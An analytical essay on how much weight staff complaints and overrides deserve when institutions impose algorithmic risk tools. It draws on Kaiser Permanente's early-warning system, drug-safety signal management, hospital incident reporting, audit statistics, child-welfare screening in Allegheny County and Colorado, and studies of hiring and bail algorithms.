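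The team's complaints would still have been true, because the false alarms took up its time whoever had caused them. A hospital that dismissed the reports as temporary startup problems would have missed the data-entry problem that explained the false alarms. After a year, most alerts still came from recording errors, and hospital mortality was no different from before the software was introduced.

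Managers may notice the same early problems as staff. In Kaiser Permanente's *KP-CNA Bargaining Update #12*, the company told the union that it would pause expansion of a clinical alert system for a month because nurses and managers had both raised concerns about the rollout. The managers were not bargaining for a contract, so the union's motive is a poor explanation for those concerns.

Complaints caused by unfamiliarity should fade as staff get used to a tool, so complaints that persist are more likely to reflect a fault in the tool itself. The UC Davis spokesperson pointed out, presumably to reassure, that the hospital had used the monitoring platform since May 2022, but this also makes unfamiliarity a weaker explanation for the false alarms. A hospital could also compare veterans with new recruits, who have to learn the tool but have no older way of working to miss.

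### Discretion often protects habit

Kaiser Permanente's nurses disliked the old acuity system, GRASP, and now dislike its replacement, Epic's score. In *KP-CNA Bargaining Update #8*, the company says Epic's score addresses many of the issues nurses had raised about GRASP. A sceptic would conclude that nurses object to any system that measures their work, but the two tools could share a flaw. The company also treated the complaints about GRASP as sound enough to cite in favour of Epic's score.

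There is good evidence that experts overrate their own judgement. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a review of 136 studies in which algorithms predicted human health and behaviour 10% better than people on average, and a 1986 experiment in which people with more expertise relied less on a formula and did worse as a result. A good tool ought to change the habit of the caseworkers in Washington State whose risk ratings followed their opinion of how well parents cooperated.

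Dietvorst (2020), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. Some of the hostility to imposed tools is therefore probably a reaction to losing control, and would shrink if staff regained a little of it. Complaints about a tool that staff cannot adjust, such as the one Australian aged-care assessors use, probably overstate its errors, but an institution that removes all control causes this distortion itself and then blames staff for it. Whether discretion improves decisions is a separate question, which depends on how often staff are right when they override the tool.

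### Kaiser Permanente's early-warning system

The sceptics' strongest example is the Advance Alert Monitor, which runs in 21 Kaiser Permanente hospitals in Northern California. Nurses' unions criticise it, but a study of more than half a million hospital stays found fewer deaths where it was in use.

*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes how the alert system works. Every hour, a statistical model uses each ward patient's test results, vital signs and history to estimate the risk of an unplanned transfer to intensive care or death on the ward in the next 12 hours. When the risk reaches 8%, an alert goes to a specially trained nurse working remotely, and ward staff do not see it. The remote nurse reviews the chart and contacts a rapid-response nurse at the hospital, who assesses the patient and calls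 the doctor. The doctor can then bring in palliative care or start a rescue plan, which may include a move to intensive care.

The company introduced the system at 19 hospitals at different times between August 2016 and February 2019. The researchers used old records to calculate scores for patients at hospitals without the system and find those who would have set off an alert. They compared 15,487 stays in which an alert led to a response with 28,462 in which it would have. Within 30 days of the alert, 15.8% of the first group and 20.4% of the second had died. After adjusting for severity of illness, diagnosis, trends over time and other differences, the researchers estimated that the risk of death was 16% lower with the system, with a plausible range of 10% to 22%. Patients who never reached the threshold did no worse, so the extra attention to others does not seem to have harmed them.

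Escobar and colleagues estimate from this that 520 deaths are avoided per year, with a range from 209 to 831. The central figure looks a little high, because their rate of 3.0 deaths avoided per 1,000 patients, multiplied by the 153,000 hospital stays a year they cite, gives about 460.

The study has larger limits than that. Only the first three hospitals adopted the system in random order, and the rest followed an order based on geography and convenience. The researchers looked for changes in treatment and monitoring that might explain the lower mortality and found none of clinical significance. They could not rule out "broad institutional cultural change" as the cause. Most of them worked for Kaiser Permanente, which also paid for part of the research.

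AHRQ's *Advance Alert Monitor Program* (2023), a profile by the American government's health-quality agency, says that each hospital using the system also had to dedicate the equivalent of 4.2 full-time nurses to rapid response, enough to keep one on duty at all times (168 hours a week divided by 40). These nurses had no regular patients and had to act on an alert within three hours. The study evaluated the software and this staffing together, so it cannot separate their contributions to the lower mortality. Kaiser Permanente nonetheless wrote on its website for staff that the system was "responsible for saving 520 lives per year", a stronger claim than the researchers' conclusion that its use was associated with lower mortality.

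The union's complaint is narrower and concerns the tool's accuracy. At the April 2024 protest, Michelle Gutierrez Vo, a president of the California Nurses Association, said nurses had reported that the tool gave inaccurate alarms and failed to detect some patients, according to KQED's *Nurses Warn Patient Safety at Risk as AI Use Spreads* (2024). She works at a family medicine clinic, so she was presumably passing on what hospital nurses had told her, and the article gives no numbers.

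Both faults appear in the researchers' own figures. At the alert threshold, the model catches 49% of the patients who deteriorate. A patient who only just reaches the threshold has about an 8% chance of deteriorating within 12 hours, so more than nine in ten such alerts are not followed by deterioration in that time. The nurses were right, but the same complaint would be true of nearly any warning system good enough to use. It is also compatible with the study's findings, because the complaint is about the software's accuracy and the study measures what happened to patients.

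National Nurses United's more general objection, that AI makes nurses respond to excessive alerts, does not apply well to this system. Paulson, Dummett and colleagues (2020), in *What do we do after the pilot is done?*, report about 16,000 alerts a year across the 21 hospitals, or roughly two a day in each. Remote nurses screen the alerts first, an arrangement the company chose to spare ward staff from alert fatigue. Escobar and colleagues contrast this system with a study of an automated version of a standard early-warning score. In that study, ward nurses largely ignored the score, and clinicians' frustration with the alerts was consistent with the outcomes, since neither deaths nor transfers to intensive care changed.

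Later evaluations are mixed. An abstract by Bakkes and colleagues for the *43rd International Symposium on Intensive Care & Emergency Medicine* (2024) reports a test of the Kaiser model on 88,561 admissions to a Dutch hospital. The model ranked patients better than the standard score (AUC 0.785 against 0.726), but its alarms caught only 31.8% of the patients who went on to have a serious event. Retraining it on local data raised that share to 49.9%. Nurses at one hospital who complain that the model misses patients may be describing a real drop in performance that a study from another hospital would not show.

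Evidence on similar systems is no firmer. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, published in January 2026, reports cardiac arrests in 1.06% of patients when staff acted on their alerts and 2.07% when staff did not. Since staff chose which alerts to act on, the difference could reflect their judgement or the patients' condition as much as the software. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* cites a Cochrane review, a systematic survey of the medical evidence, that found no consistent benefit to patients from warning scores combined with response teams. Kaiser Permanente's result is among the more favourable in this literature.

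The case does weaken the inference from nurses' reports of false alarms and missed patients to the conclusion that the system is harming patients. It is much weaker evidence about whether the software was worth adopting, since nobody has shown how many of those lives a nurse with no regular patients would have saved without it.

### Staff also have reasons to stay silent

Sceptics point to the pressures that produce complaints but tend to overlook those that suppress them. One is automation bias, the tendency to accept a tool's output without enough checking, which can keep staff from noticing mistakes they would otherwise report. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) found in three experiments in a medical setting that warning people about AI's errors made them less likely to carry its biases into their own decisions.

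Fear can also affect what staff report. Several nurses spoke to The Markup anonymously because they expected retaliation. Pa Vue, a call-centre nurse and union representative, said she had seen colleagues get lower performance scores for following their own professional judgement over the software's recommendations.

Fear affects the evidence differently from a motive to complain. Suppose that in the 60% and 10% example, fear silences half of those who would have complained. Staff now complain 30% of the time about a bad tool and 5% about a good one. The ratio is still 6, so a complaint is as strong evidence as before, but silence is weaker evidence that the tool is good. Without fear, hearing no complaint would lower the chance that the tool is bad from 50% to 31%, but with fear it lowers it only to 42%.

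Staff also cannot complain about software they do not know about. The California Nurses Association says Kaiser Permanente does not always give the notice of new technology that its contract requires, and the union now asks members to report any they find. Kaiser declined to give The Markup a list of the AI systems it uses.

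## The view that staff reports should start an investigation, not settle it

Drug regulators, who receive many more unreliable reports than any hospital manager does, routinely treat a report as good evidence that something may be failing and of where to look, but as poor evidence of how often it fails. Public auditors can work the same way, including the US Government Accountability Office, which has reported on the patent office, and Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman, who looked into the aged-care tool.

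One confirmed case is enough to show that a fault exists. An investigator could test the Kaiser Permanente nurses' complaint about bladder irrigation by comparing a few such patients' charts with their acuity scores. But reports can't show what share of all scores are wrong, however many there are, because they leave out the patients nobody wrote about.

### How drug regulators get from reports to rates

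Drug monitoring starts with spontaneous reports, unprompted accounts of suspected side effects from doctors, patients and manufacturers. In the United States, these go to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA warns that some reports in its database are duplicates, that the reports are unverified, and that the drug may not have caused the event. It also warns that the reports can't show how often a side effect occurs. Undated FDA slides add that publicity and time on the market affect how many reports arrive. Complaints about software have the same weaknesses, since a strike or a news story can quickly multiply them.

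Several reports can still add up to a signal. In the European Medicines Agency's *Questions & answers on signal management* (2026), a signal is information suggesting that a drug may cause an event, "judged to be of sufficient likelihood to justify verificatory action". That document and the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) describe six steps:

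1. **Detection.** Regulators and companies search a shared database of reports, by reading individual cases, running statistics or both.
2. **Validation.** Whoever found the pattern removes duplicates and checks whether the timing fits, whether symptoms stopped when patients stopped the drug, and whether something else could explain them.
3. **Confirmation.** The official or country responsible for the drug has 30 days to decide whether the European safety committee should take up the signal.
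4. **Analysis and prioritisation.** The committee judges how much harm is at stake and sets a timetable.
5. **Assessment.** Companies usually have two months to supply further data, and the committee then has 60 days to assess it.
6. **Recommendation.** The committee can close the matter, require a study, change the product information or restrict the drug.

A reliable rate is usually available only at the fifth step. Trials and health records cover everyone who took the drug, including people who had no trouble with it, so they supply the denominator that the reports lack.

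In July 2023 European regulators began reviewing GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity, after reports of suicidal thoughts in people taking them. They were soon analysing about 150 reports, according to the European Medicines Agency's *EMA statement on ongoing review of GLP-1 receptor agonists*. By April 2024 the safety committee had concluded that the evidence, including two studies of electronic health records, did not support a link. The FDA (2026) pooled 91 trials with 107,910 patients, then compared self-harm among more than 2.2 million people starting either a GLP-1 drug or another kind of diabetes drug. It found no increased risk and asked manufacturers to remove the warning about suicidal thoughts from three weight-loss products.

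The other signal concerned NAION, an optic nerve condition that can cause sudden vision loss. Danish regulators received their first reports of it in patients on semaglutide, a GLP-1 drug, in summer 2024. They had 28 by the end of May 2025, according to the Danish Medicines Agency's *PRAC assesses that NAION could be a very rare side effect* (2025). After two large studies of Danish registers raised the same concern, the European committee investigated and concluded that NAION was a side effect. Adults with type 2 diabetes who take the drug have about twice the usual risk, or one extra case for every 10,000 people treated for a year, according to the European Medicines Agency's *PRAC concludes eye condition NAION is a very rare side effect* (2025).

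The 28 reports came only from Denmark, so the two counts aren't strictly comparable. Even so, ranking the two dangers by number of reports would probably have put them in the wrong order.

Staff spontaneously report problems with an imposed tool through overrides, objection forms and complaints. On this view, several people describing the same fault is a signal to investigate by checking a sample of all the tool's cases, including those nobody complained about.

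### How much voluntary reporting misses

Hospitals have long asked staff to report incidents, and investigators have measured how many go unreported. The best-known figure comes from *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), a report by the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services. Reviewers examined the records of 780 patients on Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans, who had left hospital in October 2008. They found 302 events in which care had harmed a patient. Investigators then asked the hospitals which of these events staff had reported.

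Staff had reported 40 (14%) of the 293 events the hospitals answered for, including two of the 18 that ended in permanent disability or death. The true share may be somewhat higher, because the request came two years after the events and some hospitals may have lost reports or withheld them for fear of liability.

Multiplying the number of reports by seven does not give the true number of events, because the share reported depends on the kind of event. Staff had reported every fall in the sample but only one of 17 catheter problems. At those rates, a hospital that received ten reports of each would have had ten falls and about 170 catheter problems. Administrators thought that staff had not seen most of the unreported events as reportable, often because nobody had made an obvious mistake or because the harm was common or expected.

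Software faults probably follow a similar pattern. A nurse can report a false alarm as soon as it happens, as with a fall. When the software fails to flag a patient it should have flagged, no event prompts anyone to fill in a form, and staff may stop reporting an error they see every day. The 14% covers harm from all kinds of care, though, so it is only a rough guide to how much staff would report about a tool.

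Administrators at the 34 hospitals where staff had reported an event still relied on the reports, mainly because staff supplied details of the patient and the circumstances that other methods missed. But 22 of them said that under-reporting made their measures of harm inaccurate. Ten pointed out that a rise in reports could mean either more harm or better reporting.

A newer study found that hospitals captured a larger share of patient harm events, but it doesn't show that staff now report more. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, published in July 2025, examined harm to patients who had left hospital in October 2018. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, hospitals had missed 49% of 266 events, and it was unclear whether they had captured another 16%. That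 leaves 94 events, or 35%, that they definitely captured, compared with 14% in the earlier study. However, the newer figure counts events captured by any means, and most of the 94 came to light through reviews of medical records or real-time monitoring.

### An audit in two stages

Measuring a tool's error rate requires checking cases that drew no complaint. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tool answers yes or no in 10,000 cases and that staff record their own answers, ideally before they see the tool's. The two disagree in 1,200 cases. Because there are only two possible answers, one side must be right in each of these. In the other 8,800, both are right or both are wrong.

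Independent reviewers, who don't know which answer came from whom, check 100 disagreements and 100 agreements picked at random.

| | Cases | Tool wrong, per 100 reviewed | Estimated tool errors | Plausible range (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 1,200 | 55 | 660 | 540 to 780 |
| Agreements | 8,800 | 4 | 352 | 100 to 870 |

The estimates add up to 1,012 errors, a rate of 10.1%. An auditor who checked only the disagreements would report 6.6% and miss about a third of the errors.

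Checking only disagreements also rewards institutions for pressing staff to conform. If staff start giving in to the tool in half of the cases where they now rightly disagree with it, the disagreements will contain 330 tool errors, and the apparent error rate will fall to 3.3%. The tool will make as many errors as before, but the other 330 will now be among the agreements, which nobody checks.

The weak point of the full audit is the figure of 352, because each mistake that reviewers find among the agreements stands for 88 cases, compared with 12 for each one among the disagreements. Had the reviewers found three shared mistakes instead of four, the estimated error rate would have dropped from 10.1% to 9.2%. Four in 100 is also compatible with a true share of about 1% to 10%, so even if the 660 were exactly right, the tool's overall error rate could be between 7.6% and 15.3%.

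If reviewers check *n* of the *N* cases in a group and find a share *p* wrong, the estimated number of errors in that group has a standard error, or typical sampling error, of *N*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). This is about 60 errors for the disagreements and 172 for the agreements. Because the two samples are independent, the total has a standard error of √(60² + 172²), or about 182. Checking 400 more disagreements would lower that only to about 174, while checking 400 more agreements would lower it to about 98. The agreement sample should therefore be larger, even though most of those cases will turn out to be correct. For 200 reviews in total, the best split is roughly 50 disagreements and 150 agreements.

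Even if reviewers found no shared mistakes in a sample of 100 agreements, the true share could still be about 3%, which would be more than 260 errors.

An auditor who only wants to know whether the tool does better than staff can skip the cases where the two agree, because shared mistakes count equally against both. In this example, staff were wrong in 540 of the disagreements and the tool in 660. Those totals are too close for a sample of 100 to show reliably which is larger.

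The inspector general's 2012 figures come from a two-stage review. Doctors examined a patient's records only if the bill listed a diagnosis the patient had not had on admission, nurses reading the records saw signs of harm, or the patient returned to hospital within 30 days. These screens selected 420 of the 780 patients, so the 302 events exclude any harm to the other 360 that all three screens missed. Such gaps are less likely with three different screens than with one. UCLA Health's reviewers checked only mismatches, so a complete audit would also need a sample of the 1,293 surveys in which nurses and the acuity score matched.

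### Objections to waiting for an investigation

Nurses who say that a score leaves their shifts short-staffed may reasonably ask what happens to patients during an investigation. In the NAION case, more than a year passed between the first Danish reports and the change to the product information on 30 September 2025. The FDA took two and a half years to finish investigating the suicide reports.

Regulators can act before the last study is done. The European Medicines Agency's *Signal management* includes urgent safety restrictions among the committee's options. A hospital could likewise let staff override a tool freely while auditing it. Switching the tool off is riskier, since a system like Kaiser Permanente's early-warning program may be preventing deaths. But letting nurses call for the same response to a patient the system has not flagged would have few drawbacks.

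Drug studies are also slow and large partly because the harms being studied are so rare. Detecting one extra case of NAION per 10,000 patients a year takes enormous registers. If an AI tool is wrong in 10% of cases, a hospital could measure that rate to within about three and a half percentage points by reviewing 300 random cases, which would take weeks. A sample that size would probably miss rare and dangerous faults, such as the shift handover in Michigan that left out a drug, so the sensible response to those is to investigate the reported incident itself.

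The drug model also relies on trials before a product reaches patients, which give regulators some reason to leave it on sale while they investigate. That reason is weaker for a tool tested only on its vendor's past records. National Nurses United would put the burden of proof on the hospital, and the drug model provides little reason to disagree when a tool has had no such trials.

A more serious objection is that the institution decides whether to investigate at all. Of the 40 events that staff reported in the 2012 study, hospitals investigated 28 and changed their policies after five. In the newer study, hospitals had investigated 17 of the 48 captured events for which there was enough information. They skipped some because they thought the harm could not have been prevented or was a known complication. Even when federal or state rules required hospitals to report an event, they did so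 for only five of 15, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*.

Drug regulators reduce this problem because they search the reports themselves and can require a company to run a study, so the decision to investigate isn't left to the manufacturer. Everyone involved must record each decision and the reasons for it. Staff who work with an imposed tool usually report to the institution that bought it, and hospitals get little outside supervision. Accrediting bodies told the inspector general in 2012 that they would not normally examine how a hospital collects reports unless they saw signs of trouble. In 2025 the inspector general recommended that Medicare's inspectors give priority to the rules on tracking harm, but the recommendation was closed in November without action. The objection stands unless someone other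 than management can start the inquiry, or management agrees in advance how many reports of the same fault will trigger one.

In drug safety, a signal is by definition something that justifies checking, but managers can use the word to mean "anecdote". American law requires the FDA to publish new potential signals every quarter. The FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* lists each one until the agency has evaluated it and either acted or decided that no action is needed. A hospital that files its nurses' reports as signals but checks none of them is not using the word in the drug safety sense.

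Reports are also still evidence when nobody has followed them up. In the earlier example of staff who seldom complain about good tools, a complaint raised the chance that the tool was bad from 50% to 86%. An audit might raise or lower that figure a lot. Until someone does one, the figure is still 86%, and a manager who acts as if it were 50% is ignoring evidence.

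## When staff and tool disagree, how often staff are right

A worker who is less accurate than a tool is wrong in most of her disagreements with it, but she can still catch most of its mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tool answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 90% of cases and a worker in 85%, and that she is no more likely to err on the cases the tool gets wrong than on the others. In 1,000 cases, the tool makes 100 errors, and she gives the right answer in 85 of those cases. She also gives the wrong answer in 135 of the 900 cases the tool gets right. They therefore disagree in 220 cases, and she is right in 85 of them, or about 39%.

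A quicker way to get the same result is to divide her odds of being right by the tool's. Her odds are 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, and the tool's are 0.90/0.10, or 9. The odds in her favour when they disagree are therefore about 0.63 to 1, which is equivalent to a 39% chance that she is right.

Whether 39% is a good score depends on how the institution uses her objections. If she could override the tool every time they disagreed, accuracy would fall from 90% to her own 85%. If someone reviews the cases she disputes, though, her objections are very useful, because the tool is wrong in 39% of those cases, compared with 10% of all cases and under 2% of the cases where she agrees with it (15 of 780). So staff may be good at identifying where a tool fails even if letting them override it would make decisions less accurate.

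In practice, the worker's and the tool's errors are seldom independent. Some cases are hard for both, both may rely on the same faulty records, and the worker may have seen the tool's answer before forming her own. With the same two accuracies, this overlap in errors changes the result as follows.

| Cases both get wrong, per 1,000 | Disagreements | Tool errors among them | Share in which the worker is right |
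|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (independent) | 220 | 85 | 39% |
| 50 | 150 | 50 | 33% |
| 80 | 90 | 20 | 22% |

The more the worker's errors overlap with the tool's, the more often the more accurate of the two is right when they disagree. If their accuracies were swapped, she would be right in 61%, 67% and 78% of the disagreements as the overlap grows. In both versions, though, greater overlap means that disagreements reveal fewer of the tool's errors. Finding the rest would require checking cases where the two agree, as in the two-stage audit.

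### The Allegheny County hotline

The best-studied disagreements between staff and a tool come from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Hotline staff decide whether to send each report of neglect or abuse to an investigator ("screen it in") or not ("screen it out"). In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model trained on past reports. It used county records of a family's contact with child welfare, the courts, mental health services and public benefits to estimate the chance that each child would be reported again and the chance that the child would go into foster care, both within two years. Staff saw one score from 1 to 20, the highest that any child in the family received on either estimate. If any child's foster-care score reached 18, the report became a "mandatory screen-in", which only a supervisor could screen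 out.

Then some database queries began returning zero where the records held a nonzero number, so the model treated certain families as having less history than they did. Most of the resulting scores were close to the correct ones, but they tended to be too low. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, say that the fault lasted until February 2019 and that hotline staff didn't know about it, though they could open the databases and read the correct records. According to another account of the tool, the wrong scores ended in December 2017.

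*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the accident to test whether staff go along with wrong scores. It compared the scores that staff saw with scores recalculated from the correct records. Staff overrode the tool on 34% of all the reports it marked as mandatory to screen in, and on 43% of those it marked by mistake. By the ratio test, an override was only about 1.3 times as likely when the label was wrong. One override was therefore weak evidence of a mistake, and would raise the chance that the label was wrong from 50% to about 56%.

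Staff were better at noticing risk that the score understated. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the others. Families who should have had the mandatory label were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score appeared on the screen, even when it was more than 12 points too low. Investigators' findings also support the staff's judgment. In the 11 to 15 band, investigators provided services to more than half of the families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others. But the investigators worked for the same agency as the hotline staff, so they were not fully independent judges.

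In this study, a score is "wrong" if it differs from what the model would have produced with the right inputs. The results show that staff could make up for information the model lacked, which is easier than outperforming a working model. Probably few of them noticed an error. They saw the family's history in the file and decided accordingly. Even so, a manager who had reviewed the low-scoring reports that staff kept screening in might have found families whose long histories the model had counted as zero.

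De-Arteaga and colleagues suspected that staff coped with faulty scores because they had learned the job before the tool arrived, and wondered whether newcomers would do as well. Cheng and Chouldechova examined this using reports from December 2016 to December 2019. Staff who had worked at the hotline before the tool arrived screened in more families than newer colleagues did, even for the same score and similar allegations, and their decisions followed the scores less closely. But the study found no evidence that they were better at making up for faulty scores. Experience seems to affect how often people disagree with a tool more than how often their disagreement is correct, so a high override rate among experienced staff is weak evidence that the tool is failing.

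### A smaller racial gap and lower measured accuracy

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compares staff decisions between August 2016 and May 2018 with those the same tool would have made alone, assuming it screened in every child with a corrected score of 15 or more. Among children whose cases were open to discretion, the tool alone would have screened in 71% of Black children and 51% of white children for investigation, a gap of 20 percentage points. Staff who could see the score screened in 62% and 53%, a gap of 9 points. Few cut-offs make the tool look worse than 15 does, but the gap was smaller under staff at every cut-off the researchers tried.

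Before the tool arrived, staff decisions already had a gap of about 11 points between Black and white children. Afterwards, staff kept the tool from widening it. Of all the Black children reported, they screened out 22% whom the tool would have screened in, and screened in 13% whom it would have screened out. For white children, the figures were 18% and about 19.5%. The 19.5% is calculated from the paper's totals, although its text says 29.5%.

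In July 2021 the researchers watched and interviewed 13 staff. Many said the tool scored families too high if they had a lot of contact with public services. One caseworker explained that a poor family's therapy appears in county records, but therapy doesn't appear there when a family with private insurance sees a private therapist. In one report the researchers observed, the score was 20, largely because of the family's history, but the caseworker saw no point in sending an investigator because the child was already in custody. Some staff said they deliberately adjusted for bias in who gets reported. For others the narrower gap was, in one supervisor's words, "not the intention, just the outcome".

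A smaller gap does not prove that staff were right, because the two groups of families might differ in how much help they need. Cheng and colleagues estimate that the tool would have been right for 51.0% of children, against 46.5% for staff. Their figures imply that staff and tool differed on about 36% of children, and that staff were right in about 44% of those disagreements, much like the worker in the invented example. Staff and tool were both wrong about roughly a third of all children, compared with the 26% or so expected if their errors were independent.

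Both accuracy figures are close to chance partly because of how a correct decision was defined. A decision to investigate counted as right only if the child went into foster care within two years or someone reported the child again within two months. If an investigator visited, got the family help and nothing further happened, the decision counted as a mistake. Staff also objected to this definition, pointing out that divorced parents report each other out of spite and that some children go into care because of conflict with their parents, not abuse. They were mostly trying to judge whether the child was safe at the time, but the measure tested how well their decisions predicted later events.

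All these results come from an earlier version of the tool. In November 2018 the county replaced it with one that predicts only foster care placement, after the tool's designers had noted problems with predicting repeat reports. Only the findings about staff behaviour carry over to other tools.

### Outcomes that nobody can observe

To judge whether the staff or the tool was right, someone has to know what would have happened under the other decision, and often no record of that can exist.

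| Decision | What the records show | What nobody can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline screens a report out | Later reports, removals and hospital visits | What an investigator would have found or prevented |
| Hotline sends an investigator | What the investigator found and how the child fared | How the child would have fared without the visit |
| Judge detains a defendant | Nothing that tests the forecast | Whether the defendant would have returned to court |
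| Manager rejects an applicant | Nothing that tests the forecast | How long the applicant would have stayed |

If a tool recommends releasing a defendant and the judge detains him, he cannot miss his court date, so no outcome can show that the judge was wrong. If the judge releases someone the tool would detain, the outcome can be observed. An evaluator who relies on recorded outcomes can therefore check only the overrides in which the judge chose release.

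At the hotline, the screening decision also affects the outcome used to judge whether staff or the tool was right. Only the agency can remove a child, so a child whom staff screen out is less likely to go into care, whatever the danger at home, and this makes staff look right. The same child is presumably more likely to be reported again, because nobody has dealt with the problem, and this makes staff look wrong. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that these effects may distort their estimate of the tool's accuracy, and nobody knows by how much.

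Also, a single case can hardly ever show a risk score to be wrong. In a later Colorado trial of a similar tool, children with the top score of 20 had a 48% chance of entering foster care within two years. If a team screens out such a child and the child does not enter foster care, that doesn't refute the score, because the odds were already slightly against foster care. Only groups of cases can show whether staff were choosing well.

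When cases reach decision-makers more or less at random, researchers can get around the missing outcomes by comparing decision-makers. For example, the defendants a lenient judge releases give some idea of how those a strict judge detains would have behaved. Researchers can also use an outcome that the agency does not control. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) did this for the Colorado trial by obtaining hospital records for the whole state.

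The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. Teams of about five people discussed each report and decided whether to investigate. For about half of the families, chosen at random, the teams could also see a score from 1 to 20 based on the family's history. They did not have to look at the score, but they wrote it down in at least 73% of cases. Children whose teams had access to the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. On a combined index of visits associated with maltreatment, the improvement was 0.05 standard deviations, which is small and only just statistically significant.

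Teams that saw the score chose better among all the children they discussed, including those on whom they went against the score, though they did not investigate more high-scoring children. Among children who scored 20 but whom staff screened out, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the team had not seen the score and 0.1 above average when it had. The groups were small, and the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. It suggests that staff who saw the score mostly had good reasons for going against it, and that staff who did not see it were missing some children in danger.

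Grimon and Mills then estimated how the tool would have done alone if it had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. They assumed, in the tool's favor, that children whom staff had investigated but the tool would not have would have been no worse off without the investigation. For children whom only the tool would have investigated, they tried a range of values for how much an investigation helps. Within the range they thought realistic, staff who had the score did slightly better than this best case for the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant. It is fair to conclude that the staff's disagreements with the tool did no detectable harm and possibly some good.

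The trial's conditions favoured staff. The designers had deliberately left the current allegation out of the score, managers had trained the teams not to rely on the score alone, and everyone was free to ignore it. Few of the imposed tools that nurses and assessors complain about meet all three of these conditions.

### How staff explain a disagreement

Statistics on overrides cannot show what people were thinking. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in which teams in Douglas County, Colorado, discussed 207 reports soon after the county introduced a similar score. Some teams could look up the score, but only after forming a first view.

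When the score matched the team's view, the team said so and moved on, and the researchers never heard anyone question the score. Teams tended to ignore scores in the middle of the range, which one caseworker called "useless". When a high or low score differed from their view, they usually looked for a fault in the tool. Scores changed only two decisions: a score of 16 led one team to take ambiguous signs of physical abuse more seriously, and a score of 20 led a team to alert colleagues who were already reviewing the family.

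Many of the staff's explanations were sound. The tool had no information about an injury described in that day's report, a recent divorce or a step-parent who had just moved in. Other explanations were guesses. Some staff assumed that a parent's criminal record would raise the score, but the model did not use parents' criminal records. In a complaint about a tool, the observation ("this family scored 19 and we see no danger") is therefore more reliable than the explanation that follows it, and an investigator should assess the two separately.

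The teams welcomed scores that backed them up, which counts against the idea that their objections were plain hostility to algorithms. However, the recordings are early, the county has since updated the tool, and staff knew that researchers were watching them.

More recent data come from a large county in the western United States, where a fault in the records software let teams see the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, analysed about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023. They report that access to the score led staff to screen in fewer low-risk children but no more high-risk ones, and that the effect faded over time. They also found that the score predicted removals from home better than the staff's decisions did.

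This last result is serious evidence in the tool's favour. Removals usually follow an investigation, so removal records should favour the staff who choose whom to investigate, yet the score still did better. Under the law, though, staff are meant to judge the current allegation, which the score leaves out. The estimate of the tool's effect on decisions is less reliable. The paper's abstract describes a comparison of morning and afternoon teams before and after the tool arrived, but according to its discussion of limitations, unreliable timestamps made such a comparison impossible. Vaithianathan also works at the research centre that developed the tools in Allegheny County and Colorado.

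### Managers and judges who overrule algorithms

Studies outside child welfare give a much less favourable picture of human discretion. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) examined 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. Managers could overrule the test's hiring recommendations. An early version of the paper reported that testing lengthened the time new recruits stayed by about 15%. Among managers with similar pools of applicants, those who made more exceptions ended up with worse recruits on average. The researchers concluded that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken, and not only because they have information it doesn't capture.

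The study compares managers, so it does not show that every exception was a mistake. We would also expect the same result from anyone less accurate than the tool. A manager who is right in 39% of disputes will hire worse people by overruling the test, but the firm could still learn something about the test by studying the exceptions.

The evidence on bail judges is harder to dismiss. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) develops a method for judging overrides even though outcomes exist for only some defendants. It found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of the overrides were no better than random. If a judge picks the cases to override at random, the algorithm is no more likely to be wrong in those cases than in any others. In the invented example, the tool would then be wrong in 10% of disputed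 cases, the same rate as everywhere else, rather than 39%. Such overrides neither improve decisions nor help show where the tool is wrong.

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Angelova and colleagues found signs that these judges made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and reacted less strongly to striking events. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, the sample was only 62 judges, so about six beat the algorithm. That is too few to establish what makes someone good at overriding a tool, but enough to show that some people's objections can deserve attention even when the group does poorly on average. An institution that records overrides and outcomes by person could identify these people, though it would need many cases for each.

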